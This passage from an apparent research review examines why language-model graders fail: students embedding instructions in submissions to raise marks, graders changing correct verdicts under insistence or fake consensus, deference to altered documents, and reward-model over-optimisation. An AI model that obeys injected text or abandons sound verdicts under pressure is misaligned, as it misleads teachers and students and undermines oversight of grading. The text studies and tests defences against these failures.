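If DPO can either remove the fault or leave it in place, depending on the preference pairs, then what the pairs favor matters more than the use of preferences. Zverev and colleagues' comparison of training methods supports this. Across seven open models, SFT and DPO on suitable examples both raised average separation from 37.5% to about 95%. Both also lowered the rate at which the models acted on questions that really were instructions, by 18 to 20 points. So graders may well need different training data, as *The Compliance Paradox* proposes, but they don't obviously need a different kind of training.

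Preference training may still have caused the fault, since a method can fix a problem that it created earlier with other data. Preference pairs that reward ignoring instructions from the wrong source should also make an over-obedient model less obedient, so we can't tell from the success of these defences which fault they fixed.

### Keeping student text apart in a working grader

Grading systems can also separate the sources without retraining the model. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) describes a system that marked four assessments in a machine-learning course with 24 students. The students submitted notebooks that mixed code, charts and written analysis. Before grading, software cleans the student's text, places it between boundary markers and disables any copies of those markers that the student included. The model must reply in a fixed format, and the software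 forces each score into the permitted range. Staff review every score before release.

To test these protections, the researchers wrote one weak answer to each of three questions, and six altered versions of each answer designed to get a higher mark. The figures below are average changes from the unaltered answer.

| Grader | Written question (6 marks) | Regression question (10 marks) | Open-ended question (8 marks) |
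|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.00 | +1.00 | −0.83 |

None of the six types of alteration raised a mark from gpt-4.1. All six raised gpt-4.1-mini's mark for the regression question, but only by one mark out of ten, whereas *The Compliance Paradox* reports near-full marks. Even that gain may not reflect compliance, because the six versions share one baseline, and an unusually low mark for the original answer would make all of them look inflated. When the researchers regraded a real assignment five times, gpt-4.1-mini gave only 47.8% of students the same total each time. Marks for the open-ended question fell, although the added text was meant to raise them, and Hajizada and colleagues suggest that some of it drew attention to weaknesses in the answer.

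The system did well, but the boundary markers may not be the reason, because the researchers never tested it without the protections. The model clearly mattered, since the two graders performed differently with the same protections. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, likewise found that a short-answer grader resisted embedded instructions, yet its marks were sensitive to synonym substitution, which separating the grader's instructions from the text under review would not fix.

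### Are confusion and over-obedience the same fault?

A sceptic could say that confusion about sources and excessive obedience are the same failure. A model that carries out requests wherever they appear shows both, and the student gets the same mark either way. Even the crow question fits both descriptions, because a model too eager to help would also answer it.

But the two faults arise at different steps. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the model's job into finding the instructions in a prompt, deciding which of them apply, and following only those in its response. A grader that mistakes the student's text for an instruction goes wrong in one of the first two steps, while an over-obedient grader could get both right and still grant the student's request.

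The two explanations also predict different results when a script asks for a lower mark. If a grader mistakes a script's requests for instructions, a request for a lower mark should work as readily as a request for a higher one. A grader that had learned to be agreeable should be readier to raise marks than to lower them, because few people are pleased by a low mark. *The Compliance Paradox* and *Beyond Unit Tests* only tried to raise marks, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations. Even a test with requests for lower marks wouldn't rule out a grader that had learned to obey anyone, since it would lower marks on request too.

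Clearly marking the sources is the more useful test, because it should help a confused grader but make little difference to one that grants requests regardless of their source. The best prompt that Zverev and colleagues found for GPT-4 raised its separation score from 20.8% to 95.3%. However, the prompt also told the model not to follow instructions in the data, so the gain might itself reflect obedience. GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. In *SecAlign*, marking the data and changing nothing else reduced failures only from 51% to 50% in one model and from 75% to 73% in another. That isn't good evidence of over-obedience, because a model that has never learned what the marks mean will stay confused.

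*ASIDE* avoids most of these problems. It rotates the vector of every data token by a fixed amount, which marks the token as data from the model's first layer onward. Zverev and colleagues trained models with and without the rotation on the same ordinary examples, none of which taught them to resist instructions in the data. The rotation raised separation scores by 12 to 44 points. The obvious explanation is that the models had better information about each token's source, which means that confusion about the source caused a substantial part of the fault in these models. The models were fairly small, though, and weren't marking student work.

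*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect with no training. Strengthening the influence of higher-ranking text inside the model and weakening that of conflicting text raised accuracy on controlled conflicts from under 18% to as much as 92%. This result is less informative about the cause, since weakening a request should reduce its effect whether the model misreads it or defers to it.

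Separating the sources can't help when the pressure comes from the teacher, because the grader is supposed to listen to the teacher.

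## How graders react to pressure to change a verdict

Sometimes a teacher or student pressures a grader openly by saying that its verdict is wrong, and the grader has to decide whether to change it. Refusing every time would be as bad as agreeing every time, since some first verdicts are mistakes.

### When a grader should change its mind

Suppose a grader can't run a program but thinks there is an 80% chance that it will crash on an empty list, so the grader takes marks off. Someone then objects.

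If the objector points to a line that handles empty lists, the grader can read the line and check whether it works. If it does, the grader should raise the mark, regardless of who pointed it out.

Or the objector may be the teacher, who reports running the program on an empty list without a crash. The grader can't check this, but the teacher was in a position to know. If such reports are right 95% of the time, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

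$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

The mark should go up here too, because the grader has good reason to defer.

Now suppose the student simply insists that the program works. Students with faulty programs would do this almost as often as students with working ones. If the rates are 50% and 60%, the chance of a crash falls only from 80% to 77%, so the mark should stay the same. A grader that raises it has given in to insistence alone, and this is the only one of the three revisions that is clearly a fault.

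Even a user's insistence is weak evidence, so not every shift towards the user's opinion is sycophantic. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) treat an opinion as evidence and count as sycophancy only the extra shift that occurs when the opinion is the user's rather than a third party's.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that whether a revision is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether it turns out to be correct. The grader was therefore right to believe the teacher's report even if the teacher ran the wrong file by mistake, and wrong to give way to the insistent student even if the student happened to be correct. Most experiments can't apply this standard directly because they record whether the final verdict was correct, not whether the grader had good reason for it.

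### How often verdicts change

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tests nine frontier models as graders on 14 judging tasks. The graders decided whether an AI system's answer was safe, whether a statement was toxic, whether a person or a machine had written a text, and how much an answer about politics hedged or refused. They judged everything once with a two-way verdict and once on a five-point scale, where only a move of two or more points counted as a change.

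The researchers first measured how often verdicts changed for irrelevant reasons, by repeating the question, adding random characters or swapping the order of two arguments. Depending on the model, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed. Then they challenged the grader's first verdict for up to ten rounds. The scripted forms of pressure were mild doubt, a counterargument, a supposed expert's view and a supposed consensus of three reviewers. In the last test, another model read the conversation and adapted each reply to what the grader had just said.

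In the headline results, graders changed their verdicts 25% to 71% of the time under scripted pressure and 62% to 91% of the time against the adaptive persuader. Each range shows the variation across tasks, averaged over the nine graders. The first range matches the two-way tasks under the supposed consensus, and one five-point task was lower, at 19%. For the second range, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuaders changed it. A single persuader changed about half of the verdicts, as the table shows.

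| Pressure | Two-way verdicts changed, first round | Two-way, tenth round | Five-point verdicts changed, first round | Five-point, tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Supposed expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Supposed consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| All four in rotation | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
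| One adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Mild doubt is the form of pressure closest to insisting without giving a reason. Expressing it once had little effect on the five-point scale, but after ten rounds it had changed as many verdicts as a written counterargument, even though the later rounds gave graders nothing new to weigh. Verdicts also changed under simple repetition, so a few of these changes would have happened anyway, but most look like compliance.

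The supposed consensus is harder to interpret. Three reviewers independently disagreeing with a verdict would be real evidence against it, and the grader had no way to detect that these reviewers didn't exist. Some of the changes in that row may be reasonable deference to a false report.

The rates are also higher than a typical set of cases would produce, because the researchers mostly chose items on which graders were likely to be uncertain. When they repeated one two-way safety task with an unfiltered sample, scripted pressure changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, 5 to 13 percentage points lower than with the original items, but the rate for adaptive persuaders stayed at about 70%. Verdicts were more likely to change on items where the nine graders had disagreed before any pressure, so some of the changes reflect hard cases rather than weak graders.

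### Whether the changes are corrections

For the five datasets with known answers, *Jagged Judges* calls a change corrective if it moves the verdict towards the right answer and corrupting if it moves the verdict away. Under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of changes were corrupting, compared with 70% against the adaptive persuaders. Changes were significantly more likely to be corrective in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and pressure.

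The direction of the changes matters more than how often verdicts change. If a grader changed half its verdicts on appeal, always from wrong to right, appeals would make it much more accurate. Suppose instead that a grader marks 70 of 100 scripts correctly, that objections change 40 of its verdicts, and that 60% of those changes are from right to wrong. It loses 24 correct verdicts and gains 16, so appeals reduce its total from 70 to 62.

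Even if most of a grader's changes turn right verdicts into wrong ones, that doesn't show that the grader ignores the merits of an objection. In this example, the grader abandoned 34% of its right verdicts and 53% of its wrong ones, so it distinguished them somewhat better than chance. It still lost accuracy because it had more right verdicts to begin with. *Jagged Judges* concludes that graders' sycophantic tendencies "consistently overpower an accurate reassessment", but the share of changes in each direction can't establish that alone. Comparing the rates at which a grader abandons right and wrong verdicts is more informative.

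In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) measured how often graders change a verdict with and without pressure. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two answers for 100 prompts. When the researchers repeated the question, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When they argued for the answer the grader had rejected, 49% changed, rising to 74% when the challenge cited experts.

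The graders abandoned 45% of the verdicts that matched the human preference and 54% of those that didn't. A grader that weighed the challenges well would show a much bigger gap than nine points. Since 68% of the original verdicts had matched, 64% of the changes were for the worse. The graders' stated confidence wouldn't have helped identify the verdicts likely to change, because it was never below 70 out of 100.

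In a second test from the same paper, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the grader's first verdict, so about half of the challenges supported that verdict. The graders changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Afterwards, their verdicts matched the challenger's answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. If the neutral request changed nothing, as in the first test, then about 9% of verdicts would have moved towards the challenger's answer and about 11% away from it. The graders would then have changed their verdicts about as often when the challenger agreed with them as when the challenger disagreed. Deference to the challenger can't explain that. Perhaps the graders treated any further discussion as a sign that the first verdict was wrong.

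The second test also makes the 49% figure look less reliable. It used the same two models, but by the same arithmetic, challenges that opposed the first verdict succeeded only about 18% of the time.

The eight models tested in *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) gave up wrong answers more often than right ones under every kind of challenge. When the challenge stated a different answer without giving reasons, the models abandoned 92.9% of their wrong answers and 75.7% of their right ones. These results only appear to contradict *Jagged Judges*, because Kim and Khashabi deliberately chose questions so that the models were wrong about half the time. If a model were right 80% of the time, the same rates would mean that 77% of its changes were from right to wrong.

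The more worrying result is that the blunt statement worked better than an argument, succeeding 84.5% of the time compared with 56.1% for a full chain of reasoning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the reasoning came with a request to weigh it against the model's earlier analysis, so a model could have read the blunt statement as an instruction. In a cleaner comparison that used the same reasoning in both conditions, models adopted the other answer 56.1% of the time when a user raised the reasoning as an objection, but 43.6% of the time when they judged the two answers side by side. Of the eight models, only GPT-4o mini adopted the other answer more often when judging side by side.

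Meta's researchers didn't put human graders under the same pressure. Peer review offers a rough comparison, because authors can reply to their reviewers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in which 75% to 81% of scores stayed the same after the authors replied, 17% to 23% rose and about 1% fell. So when human reviewers change a score, they also almost always change it in the direction the objector wants. They do seem to respond to reasons, since *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that replies backed by evidence were more likely to raise scores.

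In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) compared AI reviewers' recommendations on 1,963 ICLR submissions with the conference's real decisions, using F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. When the reviewers also saw a reply that a language model had written on the authors' behalf, F1 fell by 5 to 10 points for the three reviewer types tested. Sahu and colleagues tentatively blame sycophancy, but a persuasive reply can also mislead a reviewer who is honestly weighing it.

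### Trusting a source that turns out to be wrong

In the example of the teacher who ran the program, deferring is reasonable because the source is usually right. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an authoritative source is wrong. The seven models it tested answered multiple-choice questions rather than grading work, but a grader with a faulty reference solution would be in much the same position.

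The 1,127 questions were about how one piece of EU law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The right answer depends on which rules are in force, much as a mark depends on the current mark scheme. Each model answered from memory, then with the true legal documents, and then with versions that the researchers had altered to support a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5% from memory, 97.5% with the true documents and 14.0% with the altered ones. GPT-OSS-120B scored 62.6%, 92.5% and 13.4%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the altered documents were leading the models to wrong answers.

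With the true documents, Gemini, the best model, scored at least 95% on all seven kinds of legal relationship in the test, so changing standards weren't the difficulty. It failed because it relied on false documents, even though the prompt allowed models to disregard misleading material.

Calling this sycophancy seems too strong for the legal questions. It is reasonable for a model that answers only 70% of them correctly from memory to rely on an official text instead, and the alterations were subtle. This justification is weaker for the medical questions that Molfetta and colleagues used for comparison. Gemini answered 86.9% of those correctly from memory but only 18.8% when given altered material. Five of the seven models fell below 20%, while the two GPT-OSS models stayed above 50%. When the material was false, four of the seven scored lower on medicine than on law, although the paper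 presents law as the area where models defer most.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested whether two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) defer more to sources or to users. A false claim changed the models' answers more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the source and the user supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer sided with the source more often. But an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and *BASIL* counts that extra shift as sycophancy.

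In one condition, the models were also told that only an independent grader would see the answer, not the user. This made little difference, so the models don't seem to have been adjusting their answers to please the reader. But training may have rewarded agreement and left a habit that persists when there is nobody to please.

### Why some graders hold firm

Developers routinely use preference training on models like the nine in *Jagged Judges*, but these graders differed greatly in how they reacted to pressure. The averages below cover all six kinds of pressure, and the last column shows how often verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question unchanged.

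| Grader | Verdicts kept, average | Lowest task | Highest task | Changed on exact repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 81.2% | 52.3% | 91.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9% | 48.3% | 93.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 60.5% | 96.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7% | 42.5% | 88.5% | 6.4% |
| Grok-4.1 | 64.6% | 48.2% | 83.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 27.7% | 81.5% | 3.7% |
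| Claude 4.6 Opus | 51.2% | 18.5% | 73.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.5% | 83.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 42.2% | 3.3% | 65.0% | 4.6% |

One grader changed 19% of its verdicts under pressure and another changed 58%, a gap we wouldn't expect if preference training alone determined how readily a grader gives way. Models from the same company weren't reliably alike either. GPT-5 changed 58% of its verdicts and GPT-5.2 changed 30%. The two Gemini models had similar averages, but many pairs of models from different companies were more alike in which kinds of pressure changed their verdicts.

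Reasoning before answering, rather than training on human preferences, may explain why some graders held firmer than others. The three firmest graders were the only three that reasoned first, because the researchers had switched reasoning off for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. In the closest comparison, the version of Grok-4.1 with reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts and the version without it kept 65%. Nine models are too few to tell how much of the spread comes from this setting, but it could be a lot.

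Graders that changed more verdicts when asked the same question again tended to change fewer under pressure. The rank correlation between instability on repetition and verdicts kept under pressure was about 0.73. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent of the nine graders on repetition but kept only half its verdicts under pressure. Choosing a grader for its consistency on repetition might therefore select one that gives in to pressure.

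The grader that resists pressure most is not necessarily the best. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's results, Opus 5 was mostly just harder to persuade than Sonnet 5. Opus adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%, and half of the suggestions in this test were correct.

Models that resist pressure better aren't always much worse at using evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small open models abandoned right answers under unsupported pressure, and how often they corrected wrong answers when shown evidence. Qwen3-8B abandoned right answers far less often than Llama-3.2-3B (17.1% versus 73.6%) and corrected wrong ones only somewhat less often (53.7% versus 64.1%). All four models also made fewer corrections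 when the same evidence appeared as the user's own claim, which is the opposite of what special deference to users would produce.

We can't tell from these experiments which stage of training made a grader give way. The released models had been through all their developers' training stages, and Dutta and Moharir say their results don't separate the effects of instruction tuning, preference training and the grading prompt. Preference training could still be the cause despite the wide spread between models, because developers use different preference data, and Blank and colleagues showed that the choice of data can make the same model firmer or more deferential. However, their checkpoints were tested as assistants defending their own answers, not as graders. Running the tests from *Jagged Judges* on an open model before and after its preference training would show whether that training also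 changes how readily a grader gives way.

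## Telling learned deference from ordinary reward-model error

If that test found that a grader deferred more after preference training, it would show that the preference stage mattered. It wouldn't show that raters had taught the model to comply, because the reward model could have learned their preferences incorrectly. Human feedback rewards obedience only if the raters' choices favour it. If they don't, the fault is ordinary reward-model error, which needs a different remedy.

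### Two gaps between a learned reward and a good one

Write $r^*$ for the reward that a perfectly accurate judge would give, $r_H$ for the reward that best describes the raters' choices, and $\hat r$ for the reward that the developers end up with. Then

$$\hat r - r^* = (\hat r - r_H) + (r_H - r^*)$$

The first bracket is ordinary reward-model error and the second is rater bias. The reward tilt is a difference between two averages, so it splits in the same way:

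$$\Delta(\hat r) = \Delta(r_H) + \Delta(\hat r - r_H)$$

The same average tilt in a finished reward model can have different sources. Suppose the tilt is 0.3 towards agreement. The raters may favour agreement by 0.3, with the model fitting them exactly, or they may favour correction by 0.2, with fitting error adding 0.5 towards agreement.

One of the three sources of ordinary error is limited data. Suppose raters are indifferent between agreeing with a false claim and correcting it. In 100 comparisons they probably won't split exactly 50 to 50, and a reward model that learns from the split can easily end up with a tilt of 0.2 or 0.3 in either direction.

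A reward model can also favor agreement because it is too simple to represent its raters' preferences. Suppose raters like agreement when the user is right (log-odds of +1) and dislike it just as much when the user is wrong (−1), and that the user is right in 90% of comparisons. A reward model that can give agreement only one score learns a value of about +0.78. It then rewards agreement with false claims, even though the raters would have preferred a correction.

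The last source of ordinary error is unfamiliar inputs. A reward model trained on ordinary chat has few relevant comparisons for scoring the marking of an exam script, so it has to extrapolate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues worried that comparisons full of valid claims might teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. That would also be ordinary error, since the raters preferred agreement only when the user's claim was valid.

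### Over-optimisation

Errors in a reward do more damage when a model trains hard against it, because optimisation favours the answers that the reward overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in the classic paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

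For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the model from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and falls back to zero when $d$ is 5.

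Gao and colleagues distinguish several reasons for the shortfall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for noise. If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, only three-quarters of any rise in the proxy score is real. But this kind of noise never makes the true reward fall. That happens only if the proxy stops tracking the true reward on unusual answers. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and a proxy that has learned this will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

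DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve from the earlier reinforcement-learning experiments also fits DPO and similar methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, as one would expect if they were too simple to capture the preferences.

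In all the experiments with a gold model, the labels are right by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up therefore can't capture a mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold model had rewarded flattery, a proxy that learned to do the same would have counted as a success.

### What more data does

Gao and colleagues found that training proxy reward models on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, so the benefit came from new comparisons.

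Newer work gives the rate of improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow. This is very slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The pattern also held when the researchers made the labels noisy, so that a third of them differed from the gold model's true ranking. Random mistakes by raters slow the learning down, but they don't push it in any particular direction.

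A preference that raters share is different. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the answer with unwarranted agreement about 58% of the time. The table compares this with a case in which raters are indifferent, showing the tilt that a reward model would learn from a given number of relevant comparisons, with a 95% margin of error.

| Relevant comparisons | Indifferent raters | Raters who choose agreement 58% of the time |
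|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 ± 0.39 | 0.32 ± 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |

More training data reduces a reward model's accidental tilt but makes the model more likely to learn its raters' bias. With 100 comparisons, a model might favour agreement or correction whether or not its raters are biased. With 10,000, a model trained on unbiased raters' judgements has almost no tilt, while one trained on biased raters' judgements has almost certainly learned their bias.

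More data can also indirectly strengthen a learned bias toward agreement. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL allowance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a reward model trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimisation. This is sensible if the labels are right, but if they favour agreement, the extra optimisation amplifies the bias.

More data doesn't fix every ordinary error, though. The reward model that could assign only one value to agreement would settle on +0.78 however many comparisons it had, unless the mix of right and wrong users changed. Fixing errors on unfamiliar inputs takes comparisons on those inputs. So if deference persists as the data grow, chance becomes an unlikely explanation, but a poor reward model could still be the cause.

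Using more varied raters might help even when adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a method can recover the factors that make an answer good under some assumptions, including that every rater cares about those factors and that no irrelevant factor influences every rater. But if all the raters like agreement, their choices can't show that it isn't a real merit, so someone has to supply outside knowledge of which claims were false.

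### Removing one bias can feed another

Removing the reward for agreement to see whether deference goes away could give a misleading answer about what causes deference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that when developers stop a reward from favouring one trait, optimisation can shift to another trait that the reward also overrates.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token, with four training runs at each of three penalty levels. Going from no penalty to the highest one shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the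 penalty had caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. The penalty might be enough by itself, because caveats add words, so it would favour confident answers even if the reward model scored hedged and unhedged answers equally. In either case, a correction for length made the model worse in a way that a check on length would have missed.

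They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another trait, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. In the proof, the same corrected reward model removes the bias with one starting model, moves it to another trait with a second and overcorrects with a third. The results differ because the starting models produce different answers, so optimisation changes them in different ways. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to optimise a model against the corrected reward, then measure its other traits as well as the targeted one. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all of that evidence.

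In a retest, one of those corrections cut the average correlation between reward and length across a benchmark from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them reward was more strongly linked to length than before.

Length and deference may also be connected. Eight models gave 14,375 open-ended replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour endorsement. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

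The same caution applies to the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed. If a grader still raised marks on request after training with that penalty, agreement might have been harmless all along, or training might have begun to favor a related trait, such as generosity, instead.

### A reward whose weights people can read

Most reward models give a score without showing what earned it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built one that anyone can inspect. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour, and used 89 of them. Three open models scored candidate answers on every item, and separately ranked the same answers by how well they followed the constitution. The researchers then found the weights that best predicted each model's rankings:

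$$r(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{89} w_j\, s_j(x,y)$$

Here $s_j$ is the answer's score on item $j$ and $w_j$ is the item's weight.

In one of their tasks, which was similar to marking, a user said that they liked or disliked a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and the model rated it from 1 to 5. To score sycophancy, the grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, got a new answer and checked whether the assessment had changed. This is better than checking whether the model praised the work, because good work deserves praise.

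The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. No human ranked the answers, so this isn't evidence about human raters. It shows that written guidance against a behaviour doesn't guarantee a reward that penalises it, and that the result can depend on which model applies the guidance.

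Even an interpretable weight doesn't fully distinguish learned deference from fitting error. A positive weight on sycophancy means that, among answers with the same scores on the other 88 items, the more sycophantic ones tended to rank higher. Gemma may have ranked them higher because they were sycophantic or because of some related quality that no item captured. Gaebler and colleagues released the rankings, so other researchers can check the choices.

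However, a visible weight is easy to change. Penalising sycophancy in the reward substantially narrowed the gap between models' ratings of liked and disliked work, including for arguments, which were absent from training. The researchers chose the best answers from fixed sets and trained the models to imitate them. They acknowledge that stronger optimisation might have shifted the pressure elsewhere.

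In another experiment, they deliberately biased the labels. They took comparisons about which job to recommend to a man or a woman and flipped a growing share of them to match gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary neural reward models became more stereotyped as the share rose, and the effect spread to film recommendations. Models trained with the rubric-based reward barely changed.

The rubric couldn't learn the bias because it had an item for whether a model treated men and women differently, but none for which of them benefited. A reward model that is too simple to capture its raters' preferences can therefore be an advantage when those preferences are bad. This limit wouldn't prevent the rubric from learning sycophancy, which has its own item, as Gemma's positive weight on it shows.

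### Why the raw labels matter

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy behaves like "a feature of the preference distribution" rather than a failure of reward modelling. Their theory can't establish this for real systems because its assumptions exclude most ordinary error. Their measurements don't settle it either, because they measured tilt in trained reward models, which combines the raters' tilt with any that the fitting added.

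To separate learned deference from reward-model error, researchers would have to use the comparisons to calculate the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement on mixed pairs. They would then fit a reward model to the same dataset and measure its tilt toward agreement on mixed pairs it hadn't seen. If the raters' figure were 0.32 and the model's were 0.50, fitting would account for the 0.18 difference. Refitting on another random half of the data would show how much of that difference was due to chance.

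Bhattacharjee and colleagues did the first half of this work, but without reward models fitted to the same comparisons, the subtraction isn't possible.

Blank and colleagues found that DPO made Olmo 3 more deferential, even though the preference comparisons rarely favoured agreement with a false belief. This may be learned deference, although it resembles ordinary error because the model learned the opposite of what the labels favoured. For about half of the pairs, the labelling rule was to prefer the stronger model's answer. The stronger model gave way to users more often than the weaker one, so the rule would have favoured giving way if the data had included arguments with users. Olmo 3 may have extended the rule to such cases, which nobody had checked. An audit of the labels therefore has to cover which model wrote each answer as well as which answer won.

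### What four accounts predict

The table compares learned deference and ordinary reward-model error with two other explanations. The first is that the grader mistakes the text under review for an instruction. The second is that it can't judge the work well, so almost anything sways it. A cell marked "tested" has direct evidence for or against it, one marked "partly" has only indirect evidence, and an unmarked cell hasn't been tested yet.

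| Test | Deference taught by preferences | Ordinary reward error | Instruction confusion | Weak ability to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | Favour unwarranted agreement (tested) | Don't favour it, but the reward does (partly) | No bias needed | No bias needed |
| More data of the same kind | Deference persists or grows (partly) | Deference shrinks, unless the reward model is too simple (partly) | No change | Little change |
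| Different reward models, same labels | Favour agreement on the same prompts (partly) | Favour it on different prompts | No difference | No difference |
| SFT versus preference checkpoint | More deference after preference training (tested) | Rises or falls, and varies between reruns | Already present after SFT (tested) | Less deference as accuracy improves |
| Reversed labels | Deference falls (tested) | Also falls, if chance patterns in the labels caused it | Little change | More deference if accuracy falls (partly) |
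| Requests to lower a mark | Succeed less often than requests to raise one | No consistent difference | Succeed equally often | Both succeed, mostly on hard items |
| Items the model judges confidently | Some verdicts still change (tested) | Some verdicts still change (tested) | Change as often as other verdicts | Verdicts rarely change (tested) |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models acting as assistants, so most of the table is still empty for graders. Preference training has also raised deference in some models and lowered it in others. Several models gave up even their firmest answers when users objected, which suggests that weak judgement isn't the whole explanation.

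Swapping the winner and loser in every pair roughly reverses the sign of the learned reward, including any part that came from chance patterns in those pairs. The fall in deference that Blank and colleagues saw after a reversal shows that the labelled pairs caused the behaviour, but not whether the cause was a stable preference or an accident of the sample. A fresh set of comparisons from the same source would distinguish the two, because a stable preference would reappear and an accident usually wouldn't. The reversal does count against weak judgement as the explanation for deference, because the student with reversed labels scored much lower on the full question set yet almost never gave way to a bare objection.

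Shapira and colleagues found similar rates of positive tilt in three reward models, but the tilt may not have affected the same prompts in each. Even a match on individual prompts could be misleading if the models made the same mistakes because they shared a pretrained base.

### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would compare how matched checkpoints mark the same work. Researchers would use preference training to produce three models from one open SFT checkpoint, one with the original comparisons, one with the labels reversed, and one with a fresh sample of comparisons from the same raters or labelling models. The SFT checkpoint and the three models trained from it would then mark 1,000 pieces of work whose correct marks the researchers already know. Short programs would suit this, since tests can show whether they work. Each program should deserve a mark near the middle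 of the scale, so that requests to raise the mark and requests to lower it have equal room to succeed.

Each piece of work would come with a request that varies in three respects:

- **Evidence:** a bare assertion, a report from someone in a position to know, or a fact that the grader can check.
- **Source:** the teacher, the student or an uninvolved third party.
- **Direction:** a higher mark or a lower one.

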